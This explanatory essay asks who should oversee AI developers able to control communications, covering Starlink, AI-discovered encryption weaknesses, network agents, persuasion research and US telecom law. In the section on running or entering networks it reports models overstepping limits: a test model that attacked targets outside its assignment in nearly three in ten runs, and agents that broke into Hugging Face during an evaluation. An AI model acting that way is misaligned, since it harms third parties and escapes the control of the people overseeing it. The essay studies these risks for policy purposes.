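# Who should oversee an AI company whose systems could control communications

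## In what ways could an AI company control communications?

Oversight of artificial intelligence companies concerns who, outside a company's management, may inspect it and make it change course. This is most urgent when a company's systems could affect a whole country's communications. Suppose a private firm has an AI model that can weaken the encryption protecting much of the web's traffic. Who has a right to know that the model exists, who could check the firm's account of it, and who could order the firm to lock it away? Part of this scenario came true in December 2026, when the US government announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some current encryption.

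An AI developer is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A bank that only uses one of their models to run its help desk is not a developer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Oversight is the power of someone outside a company's management to inspect the company, judge what they find and compel a change. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A company can be subject to one without the other. For example, it may have to answer to a court after an accident even though nobody outside had the right to inspect it beforehand.

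Evaluation, verification and auditing are three ways to check on an AI developer. Suppose a developer claims that its newest model cannot break into a phone network and that only twenty employees can run it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, so testers would have the model try to break into a copy of a network. Verification checks whether a developer's specific claim is true, so someone might go through the access logs to count the employees who run the model. In an audit, which is broader, an outside party uses non-public information to assess the company's systems and practices against a standard. The auditor would ask whether the company's way of granting access is sound in general.

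Several bodies might provide some of this oversight. Communications regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the United States and Ofcom in Britain already supervise carriers. Private auditors could examine a developer under contract, state and federal officials can enforce statutes, and security agencies can test models for dangerous abilities. A government can decide which of a company's staff may see classified information, and a defence ministry can set conditions in its purchase contracts. Courts, legislatures and inspectors general check the government.

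Controlling communications can mean cutting people off, reading what they send, altering it, or deciding what reaches them. An AI developer could gain this control in four quite different ways, and what needs overseeing depends on which one it used.

### Owning the network

The simplest way for a company to control communications is to own the equipment, which requires no AI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, operates Starlink, a network of several thousand satellites in low orbit that delivers internet service to small dishes on the ground. SpaceX switched on the service in Ukraine in late February 2022, days after Russia invaded, at a Ukrainian minister's request. Ukrainian troops soon depended on it for messages, drone flights and artillery. Starlink divides the area it covers into small cells, so SpaceX can grant or withhold service district by district.

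Two of SpaceX's decisions that year became public later, and people often confuse them. One concerns Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that service there had never been active, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction.

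The other decision concerns the Ukrainian counter-offensive in the south. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told a senior SpaceX engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. According to the report, at least a hundred terminals went offline, and Ukrainian units lost their connections while trying to encircle Russian troops. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate. A few months before the report, Musk had written that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine.

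The account of the Kherson order relies on unnamed witnesses, and the company denies it, so it should be treated with caution. The Crimean refusal is better established because Musk described it himself. Even by his account, the head of a private company decided whether an army at war would have communications in a particular stretch of sea. He may have decided well, but no public body had given him the authority to make that decision, and none had a settled way to review it.

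Starlink, which belonged to a rocket company in 2022, now shares an owner with an AI developer. Musk founded xAI, which trains the Grok models, in 2023. xAI took over the social platform X in March 2025, and SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI. Since then, one management has been responsible for a satellite network, a social platform and a frontier AI developer. AI systems might come to decide where Starlink works, or the company might favour its own models on its own network, but both possibilities are conjecture. Nothing public shows that the combination changed any decision about coverage.

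Few other developers are in this position. Google, which trains the Gemini models, owns undersea cables, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on networks and data centres that largely belong to others. If either of them gained control over communications, it would more likely be through software and mathematics.

### Weakening encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never met agree on a secret over a line that others can tap. Each user has two keys, one public and one private. The calculation linking them is easy in one direction and, as far as anyone has publicly shown, impractically slow in the other. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to produce it. Elliptic-curve cryptography adds a known point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes only the result. On a common 256-bit curve, an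 ordinary computer using the best published general method would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to recover the secret number, a task beyond any existing machine.

Browsers, banks and phones use this mathematics to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. The proof is a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can make and anyone can check. A phone checks the maker's signature before installing a software update. An attacker who used a mathematical discovery to recover private keys could therefore control communications as well as eavesdrop on them, by posing as a bank or signing a false update that phones would accept.

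Quantum computers, which calculate with the states of quantum particles, are a different threat that cryptographers have long expected. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) explains that a large enough one would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In response, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised replacements in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The replacements use more resources. A lattice key exchange takes 2,272 bytes of traffic, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve one, according to Patton and Schwabe, and that difference alone forces engineers to rework a good deal of software.

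Two pieces of news about AI and encryption then came out within three days of each other: public mathematics about the new lattice standards, and still-undisclosed findings about encryption already in use. Much of the coverage conflated them.

#### The published lattice results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results it had found using unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain problems on structured lattices, the kind behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, so as keys grow longer, the work of breaking them grows far more slowly than the exponential rate designers had counted on.

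The method's advantage over existing attacks appears only with keys much longer than anyone uses. According to an Anthropic post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the method is dramatically slower than existing attacks at real key sizes, and the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems. Researchers who had reviewed the work said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

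Two weeks before publication, Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, who published their own view the same day as Anthropic. Their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) agrees that against the actual standards the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are themselves far from practical. It also says that it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, and leaves open whether those would reduce the computation needed to break the standards at the sizes people use. Anthropic too said that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, while its confidence in unstructured ones had risen.

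In this case, a developer made a claim about its own discovery, and outsiders who saw the mathematics largely confirmed it. Anyone with the training can now check the mathematics too.

#### The undisclosed findings

Nobody outside a small circle can do that for the other findings. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement, which the Hindustan Times quoted at length. American companies had disclosed discoveries, the agencies wrote, "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies had consulted the companies, and their assessment was that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They did not name the affected algorithms. They did expect such abilities to spread,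 including to criminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

The same day, the NSA told the operators of national security systems, the networks that carry the government's most sensitive information, to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which urged organisations to adopt the NIST algorithms as soon as possible. The two-sentence statement contains nothing about what anyone had found.

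Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the two stories are separate. He told journalists on 3 December that the discovery concerned different algorithms, which are now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that he called the discovery new and valid. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred journalists to the NSA on who had made the discovery. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

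NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, said it was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported, and called on organisations to accelerate their migration aggressively. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this assurance appears to cover the published lattice work but not the private disclosures.

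Anything more specific is conjecture, though some of it is well informed. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), an engineer who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. The agency told operators to look for those curves in their systems but still accepted RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as stopgaps. Valsorda also reasons that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be an urgent threat without a machine that could run it.

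Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, doubts that the list reveals so much. He notes that the agency had named P-384 and long RSA keys in guidance it issued before the discovery became news, so a new attack isn't needed to explain their reappearance. This objection greatly weakens the argument from the list, but not Valsorda's reasoning about quantum machines. Other hints conflict. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that officials or companies had briefed his firm and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Soghoian reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that the curve P-256 was "broken", though Schneier added that cryptographers use the word more broadly than most people do. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the advisories.

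It is fairly clear that at least one AI company has found a real weakness in at least one deployed algorithm, and that two governments know of it. The cost of an attack is not public. There is also no public sign that a company used its discovery to read or forge a message. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that "this isn't an attack" and that no data had been compromised, Arab News reported.

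The weakness will matter for as long as people rely on the old algorithms. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and his agency wants organisations to finish their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031. American agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys and until the end of 2031 for signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. They have until 2035 for the rest. Signatures take longer to replace because a system stays open to forgery until its owner has removed every old key it trusts, a difficulty Valsorda stresses. Migration also cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

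A discovery of this kind is also harder to guard than a satellite, which is large and has an owner a government can identify. An attack on an elliptic curve might fit in a short document that an employee could carry out or an intruder could copy. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raised the possibility that thieves could take such algorithms from the companies that found them. Any overseer would need to learn enough about the finding to judge the danger without adding to the number of people who could leak it. The present arrangement heavily favours secrecy. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have promised not to reveal them. Even members of Congress have had to ask for information. On 30 November, hours before the lattice papers appeared, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson requested a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and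 federal officials on whether AI models could break encryption.

### Running or entering networks

An AI company could control communications through software that has permission to change a network's settings, without owning the network or breaking its encryption. Phone carriers have automated parts of their operations for decades, using fixed rules that, for example, shift traffic away from a failing mast. They are now trying out AI agents, which are systems built on language models that pursue a goal through many steps and can use other software along the way. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent called RAN Guardian, which monitors the radio part of the network for poor performance, works out a likely cause and can carry out a correction.

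How much power such an agent holds depends on what the carrier lets it change. An agent that only recommends a repair leaves the decision with an engineer. An agent that can change the core of the network, where the carrier authenticates phones and routes calls, would have far more power. An outage at AT&T in February 2024, which did not involve AI, shows how much damage a mistake in a carrier's network can do. Staff added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the mobile network, which responded by disconnecting every device. FCC investigators found that the outage lasted at least twelve hours and blocked more than 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to 911. A developer whose agents could change the core network at several carriers could cause a failure of that size by accident, through a faulty model update, or on purpose.

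That last step is conjecture. Carriers test changes, restrict permissions and keep ways to undo changes, and a developer would have to get past all of these safeguards at more than one company. But carriers have a commercial reason to widen permissions, since an agent that must wait for a human at every step saves little labour. A carrier may also know less than it thinks about the agent it has installed. It can read the log of the agent's actions, but only the developer knows how it trained the underlying model and what changed in the latest version.

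The other way to get into a network is to hack it. People were doing this well before AI agents could. Officials said a Chinese campaign known as Salt Typhoon penetrated at least eight American telecommunications firms, according to Reuters' *US official fighting Chinese telecom intrusions urges more encryption*. AI might make such attacks faster and more numerous, since a developer can run thousands of copies of a model that hacks as well as a skilled person.

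In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that models' results on its cyber tests were ahead of the earlier trend. In September it reported on tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In nearly three out of ten runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on a software supply chain, against targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in about one run in sixteen.

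A simulated network is easier to break into than a carrier's, where staff watch for intruders and equipment of many ages behaves in unexpected ways. But real intrusions have happened too. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. None of this amounts to control of a country's phone system, but it does show that a developer's model could enter a network that the developer did not intend it to enter.

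In June 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) predicted that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available within the year despite the companies' efforts to restrict them, according to CyberScoop. The agencies cited no classified evidence, so outsiders can weigh the forecast only against published tests such as the institute's. If the forecast is right, restricting one developer's model does little more than give carriers some time to repair their systems.

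### Standing between people and information

A company can influence what a country knows without blocking or altering messages, if enough people get their information through its products. An AI assistant condenses many sources into one answer, and the user seldom sees what it left out. A social platform's ranking system determines which of thousands of posts appear first. In both cases, the company can change the results for all users at once by editing the system's instructions or retraining it.

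A crude change of this kind has already happened. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's assistant on X, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had altered the system's instructions without authorisation and against company policy. The replies were easy to spot because they were so out of place. A slight bias in answers to questions about the topic would be much harder to notice, particularly for users, who each see only their own conversation.

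Whether a tilt would work depends on how well AI persuades, and the evidence that it persuades well has become considerably stronger. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems changed minds more effectively than champion debaters. In a test with real money, the systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate. The donation result deserves more attention because donating costs people money, whereas they can change a survey answer to be agreeable or forget the argument by the evening.

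Earlier work by some of the same researchers helps to explain what makes language models persuasive. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically for persuasion increased its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and instructing it how to argue increased the effect by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. The most persuasive models packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The developer controls persuasion training, the most powerful of these methods, and a user cannot tell from a conversation whether the developer has used it.

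The evidence on feeds suggests smaller effects that reach more people. In a ten-day experiment during the 2024 American election campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 consenting users. Moving hostile partisan posts down the feed warmed participants' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a hundred-point scale, and moving them up cooled those feelings by a similar amount. The researchers did this without the platform's help. The platform's owner could make the same change for every user without telling anyone.

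Still, the people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and those in the conversations were willing to hear out a stranger's argument. In ordinary life users can close the window or ask a rival's assistant, and they also hear from friends and newspapers. No study has shown a company shifting a national election or a country's view of a war in this way. There is good evidence that one willing listener can be persuaded, but control over a public is an extrapolation from that evidence, which becomes more plausible as one assistant or feed takes a larger share of people's attention.

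### An imaginary firm

A single company can combine these routes, and an example helps show why such a company is hard to oversee. A hypothetical developer called Larkfield mainly sells network-management agents to phone carriers. It has no satellites, cables or spectrum licence, and it runs no social platform. Its agents watch for faults and reroute traffic around them, and on most nights they make changes that no engineer reviews until morning. Larkfield updates the model behind the agents every few weeks.

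Larkfield also holds a defence contract, under which its models help to protect military networks. Some of its engineers work on both products.

Larkfield's researchers find in testing that a new model can weaken some of the encryption that the carriers' customers use. The attack is expensive but works. Larkfield has not released the model, but its staff already use it to write code, including code for the agents that the carriers run. The company has told its board that the model is under tight control, and nobody outside Larkfield yet knows it exists.

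## Do governments' powers over communications companies reach an AI developer?

Governments have supervised telephone and radio companies for more than a century, and they have more power over them than over most businesses. Those powers mostly don't cover Larkfield, even though its agents can change how calls travel across several carriers' networks. American communications law applies mainly to companies that carry traffic for the public, use radio spectrum or have particular foreign ties. Larkfield carries no traffic and uses no spectrum, and we assume that its owners and staff are all American.

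### Licences and foreign owners

Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires a company to get the FCC's permission before offering telecommunications service to the public between the United States and other countries. The FCC can attach conditions to that permission and revoke it if the company breaks them. On 29 October 2026 it voted to tighten the conditions considerably. The law firm Wiley, which has represented the carriers' trade groups before the FCC, describes the new duties in *Unpacking The FCC’s International Section 214 Overhaul* (2026). Carriers will have a year from the order's effective date to adopt baseline cybersecurity practices. They must also name every owner with a stake of 5% or more, down from 10%, and report any material change within 30 days.

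Larkfield needs no authorisation, though it might appear in its customers' paperwork. According to Legal 500's *FCC To Implement Sweeping Changes To International Section 214 Framework* (2026), which relies on a draft of the order, carriers must give details of outside service providers that a foreign adversary owns or controls, that are on the FCC's list of banned suppliers, or that can get into the network from a foreign adversary's territory. An American firm with American staff fits none of these descriptions, even if its software controls much of the network.

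Companies with significant foreign owners face a closer review. The FCC refers their applications to a committee known as Team Telecom, which the Attorney General chairs and which includes the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. The committee can advise the FCC to refuse the licence, or to grant it only if the company signs a mitigation agreement. Such an agreement might let officials inspect the company's premises and give them a say in its choice of equipment suppliers and who fills sensitive posts. The agreement becomes a condition of the licence, so a company that breaches it can lose the licence. In 2021 the FCC revoked the authorisation of China Telecom's American subsidiary, partly because the company had broken promises it made to the government in 2007, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

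A mitigation agreement comes close to full oversight, since outsiders can look inside the company and make it change. But Team Telecom would never review Larkfield, which has no licence to apply for. If a foreign investor bought shares in Larkfield, a different body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, could review the deal and demand similar promises. That review would depend on who was buying the shares, so Larkfield could train a far more dangerous model without triggering one.

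### Banned suppliers

The FCC also keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It refuses to approve new devices on the list for sale in the United States, and carriers may not spend federal subsidies on listed products. The best-known entries are the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The FCC can add a supplier only after Congress, a security agency or another body named in the law finds that the supplier is a risk.

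The statute's wording could allow the FCC to add Larkfield to the list. The list covers services as well as hardware, and the FCC added the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2022. The statute describes services that can redirect users' traffic or let someone disrupt a network remotely, which Larkfield's agents can do, and it does not expressly limit the list to foreign companies. So far, though, the FCC has based its listings on foreign ties. Even when it listed a Californian company, Digitalsystem Technology, in July 2026, it cited the firm's Chinese owner and links to Chinese carriers, according to The Straits Times' *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. The FCC's most recent measure also targeted Chinese companies, with a November 2026 vote to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining American phone numbers directly,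 as HeadTopics' *Fed up with robocalls?* reported.

Listing Larkfield would still achieve only part of what an overseer needs. Carriers would have reason to stop buying its agents, but the model that can weaken encryption would stay on Larkfield's computers. A ban also does not give anyone the right to inspect the supplier. British officials inspected Huawei under a separate arrangement.

European Union law comes closer to reaching an AI developer. A 2022 directive on cybersecurity, NIS2, covers managed service providers, meaning companies that run or maintain other organisations' networks. If Larkfield sold its agents in the EU and was large enough, it would probably count as one. National authorities could then inspect its premises, order a security audit and fine it. Their inspectors could ask how Larkfield protects the systems it uses to reach the carriers, but they would have much weaker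 grounds for asking what an unreleased research model can do.

### Wiretaps

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to build their networks so that police with a court order can intercept a customer's communications. The FCC can extend the definition of a carrier to a service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service, if it finds that doing so is in the public interest. In 2005 it used that provision to cover broadband companies with their own facilities and internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. Larkfield does not replace anyone's phone service, so it would remain outside the definition.

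The Act does place one small duty on a company like Larkfield. Suppliers of software that carriers use for internal signalling or switching must provide, at a reasonable price, any changes a carrier needs to carry out wiretaps. If Larkfield's agents route calls, this duty would probably apply to it. That would make it easier for the police to listen to customers without helping anyone inspect Larkfield.

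Section 105 of the Act requires a carrier to ensure that interceptions within its "switching premises", where it connects calls, begin only with lawful authority and with the active involvement of one of its own officers or employees. An AI agent is not an employee, so a carrier that let Larkfield's software start a wiretap by itself would probably be breaking the law. The carrier, rather than Larkfield, would be responsible.

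### The President's emergency power

The strongest power is in section 606 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606). The President may close radio stations or hand control of them to a government department, but only after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. Congress added telephone and telegraph facilities in January 1942, but the President can close or take over those only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. The government must compensate the owners in both cases.

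In a war, a president could seize a carrier's network and have officials switch off Larkfield's agents. It is less clear whether he could give orders to Larkfield itself. The Communications Act defines communication by wire broadly enough to include services "incidental" to transmission, so a government lawyer could argue that software for managing a network is one of them. It would be much harder to argue that an unreleased model on Larkfield's own computers is part of a telephone system. A president who wanted the model would probably turn to other laws, such as the Defense Production Act. The discovery of a weakness in encryption also does not amount to a threat of war, so the power over wires might not be available when it was most needed.

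### What Salt Typhoon exposed

Even where these powers clearly apply, they have not kept networks secure. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official who now directs AI and technology policy at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, described one failure in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, given to a Senate subcommittee on 30 July 2026. The Chinese state-backed hackers behind Salt Typhoon, who began breaking into American carriers in 2021, reached the systems that carriers use to carry out wiretap orders. They could locate customers and intercept the calls and texts of prominent people. Their targets included Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris, all then candidates.

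The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and known flaws that carriers had not fixed, and nobody has reported that they needed a previously unknown one. In February 2026 an FBI official said that the threat was still ongoing. China denies wrongdoing.

The FCC responded in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It ruled that section 105 of CALEA already requires carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception, and that a carrier was unlikely to meet this duty without basic steps such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. It also proposed a rule requiring almost every kind of communications company to write and carry out plans for managing risks from hackers and suppliers. That rule would have given Larkfield's customers a legal reason to question it closely.

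On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. Some of the reasons in its order, *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), were legal. In the majority's view, the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules on which the public has had a chance to comment, but the earlier commission had just announced what the statute meant, five days before it lost power. The majority also objected that the ruling applied Section 105 to the whole company, when the section covers only a carrier's switching premises. It added that most courts take "interception" to mean capturing messages as they travel, so measures such as stronger passwords, which also protect stored data, went beyond the statute.

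Its other reasons were practical. The ruling set the same vague standard for every carrier, whatever its size or risk, and did not specify which weaknesses to fix first. Small companies might have spent money on defences against threats they did not face. The majority thought cooperation worked better. Some carriers had quickly reported signs of the intrusion to federal investigators, who then helped other carriers remove the hackers. Since then, carriers had agreed to fix flaws faster, review who had access to their systems, close unnecessary outbound connections and share more information. Carr added that intelligence officials had warned him the ruling would discourage this cooperation. The carriers' trade groups welcomed the vote in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), saying companies needed agility to deal with complex threats.

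Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She supported cooperation, but thought that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-backed hackers. She warned that after the next breach there would be no standard for judging whether a carrier had done enough. The majority had listed carriers' existing duties under securities and state law, and she replied that none of them had dealt with the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used.

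The majority's reading of section 105 is plausible, because the words "switching premises" must mean something. But it justifies withdrawing only the ruling, not the proposed rule. That rule would have gone through the public comment that the majority said was missing, and the FCC dropped it on policy grounds. The evidence for cooperation is also weaker than the order suggests. Much of it comes from a letter by the trade groups' lawyers, which often describes what "some" carriers have done. However, nobody has shown that the ruling would have removed the hackers any faster.

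In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the FCC's withdrawal of the old ruling was itself a rule, and that the FCC should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The FCC had argued that it was only deciding a case and returning to the earlier position, according to the GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2026). The GAO's opinion does not restore the ruling, but members of Congress could use it to seek a vote.

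The FCC has imposed some narrower duties. SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026) reports that participants in the emergency alert systems must now use strong passwords and firewalls and install security fixes promptly. The October overhaul of international licences goes further by making basic cybersecurity a condition of doing business. This probably gives the duty a firmer legal basis than the 2025 ruling did, but it applies only to companies with international authorisations.

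US Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz prefer a voluntary approach. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* describes their September 2026 bill, under which a Commerce Department working group would bring together carriers, suppliers and security experts. The bill would set out best practices and create a certificate that companies could choose to earn. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*, the certification would be independent, so outsiders would at least check the claims of companies that volunteered.

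The FCC doubts whether CALEA lets it set password rules for a carrier's back office, so it is unlikely to claim authority over the carrier's software supplier, such as an AI developer.

### Ramzanali's proposals

Ramzanali told the senators that the FCC had loosened its rules just as AI was making attackers stronger. He cited an August 2025 report in which Anthropic described how a Chinese attacker had used Claude in a campaign that appears to have compromised Vietnamese telecommunications providers. He also cited that month's break-in at Hugging Face.

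He proposed that carriers have a legal duty to strengthen their defences, starting with the kind of requirement the FCC had withdrawn. He also proposed that government agencies test AI models before deployment and work with the operators of critical infrastructure to repair the weaknesses they find. Testing would be mandatory, and developers would have to reduce the risks it revealed. He did not want testing to lead to a ban on open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, because such models help competition, research and defence against attacks.

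The duty on carriers is the easier proposal to defend. Salt Typhoon used known flaws, and fixing them would make a network harder for a person or an AI agent to break into. The duty would also apply to companies that the government already regulates. But better passwords would not protect a carrier from Larkfield, which has permission to be inside the network.

Mandatory testing would apply to Larkfield itself if the law defined deployment carefully. If deployment meant only public release, Larkfield's staff could keep using the new model to write the carriers' code for months before any official saw it. In Ramzanali's own example, OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a government test just before release would have come too late.

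### Taking over the telephones, 1918–19

The United States has twice gone well beyond ordinary regulation of communications companies. In July 1918, during the First World War, Congress authorised President Woodrow Wilson to take control of the country's telephone and telegraph systems. He put the Post Office in charge from the end of that month. A threatened strike by telegraph workers had made the matter urgent, and the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, had wanted public ownership of these systems for years.

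After the takeover, the managers of AT&T, the dominant telephone company, continued to run its network under a contract that protected its income. But Burleson controlled prices. He introduced a standard charge for connecting a telephone and raised long-distance rates, overriding state regulators, and the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in June 1919. The system kept working, and Burleson encouraged rival local companies to merge, which spared customers from needing two telephones to reach everyone in town.

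The armistice in November 1918 removed the main reason for government control little more than three months after it began. The higher charges were unpopular, and in April 1919 telephone operators in New England went on strike over pay. Congress returned the companies to their owners at the end of July 1919. Like the telephone industry then, the AI industry needs a great deal of capital and its technology is changing quickly. *The Wires Go to War* (2013), by the legal scholars Michael Janson and Christopher Yoo, concludes from the episode that industries with these two features are hard for governments to oversee.

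The 1918 takeover shows that a government can gain legal control of a communications industry within weeks. It went smoothly because AT&T cooperated and its staff stayed. If a government seized Larkfield, the researchers who understood the new model could resign, and officials might then be in charge of a system they could not safely run or even assess.

### Public directors at Comsat

Congress tried a gentler approach with satellites. Some senators wanted the government to own the technology, which public money had largely developed, and they filibustered the Communications Satellite Act in the summer of 1962. The Act passed that August and created a private company, Comsat, with unusual public duties. The telephone and telegraph carriers elected six of its fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. The FCC regulated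 Comsat's rates and had to ensure that all carriers could use the satellites on fair terms.

The arrangement worked as a way of building a satellite network. Comsat launched its first commercial satellite in 1965, and by 1969 Intelsat, the international consortium it managed, covered most of the world. The arrangement lost its rationale once private competitors could offer the same service. In 2000 Congress removed most of Comsat's special status, and the defence company Lockheed Martin bought Comsat.

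The contribution of the President's directors is harder to judge. The first three were the chairman of General Motors, the president of the University of California and the head of the main trade union federation. They brought different outlooks to the board, but the twelve other directors could always outvote them, and the Act gave them no veto, no staff to make inquiries and no duty to report to the President.

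Even so, a public director would be valuable at Larkfield as the one outsider who knew about the new model. But the director would know only what the managers had chosen to tell the board, and without a right to bring in experts, could not check whether the model was under tight control. Directors also normally owe the company confidentiality, so the law would need to specify when a public director could warn the government.

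### Public ownership and utility rules for AI

Some people now suggest similar ideas for AI, the most drastic of which is nationalisation. After the Pentagon penalised Anthropic in early 2026 for refusing to allow two military uses of its models, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he had long thought it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute discusses the remark in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, arguing that democratic states are accountable to all their people in a way that companies are not. He also warns that a company whose AI helped to build better AI could turn a small lead into one that nobody could close, and that competition would then no longer restrain it.

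A public alternative would leave private developers in business. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call for federal agencies to build models that anyone could use. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal also want the government to own data centres and hire many more AI experts. One of their reasons is independence. They ask whether a single person should be able to undercut American policy in a war, as they believe Elon Musk did with Starlink. They also think that if a model with catastrophic powers appears, it would be better for accountable officials to encounter it first, in a classified facility.

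These arguments support giving the state its own capacity to develop AI, but a public developer would not oversee private ones. Larkfield could still keep its model secret while a government laboratory built another.

Utility-style rules would bind private companies directly. Sitaraman and Pascal favour limits on foreign ownership, duties to treat customers alike, and structural separation, which stops the owner of essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that depend on it. Railways, for instance, could not own the coal companies whose goods they carried. Sitaraman and Pascal would separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers. If lawmakers extended this separation to the companies that use the models, Larkfield would have to choose between training models and running carriers' networks.

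In 1846 Samuel Morse's telegraph company adopted a rule of first come, first served, and states later applied the same principle of equal treatment to telephones. Ramzanali wants Congress to forbid AI developers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers on price, speed or quality. He mentions the coding company Windsurf. Anthropic, which was selling a rival coding tool, cut back Windsurf's access to Claude models amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. In telecommunications, such a rule could stop Larkfield from withholding its best agent from a carrier it no longer favoured. But the rule would not protect against a dangerous product, since Larkfield could supply the same flawed update to every carrier.

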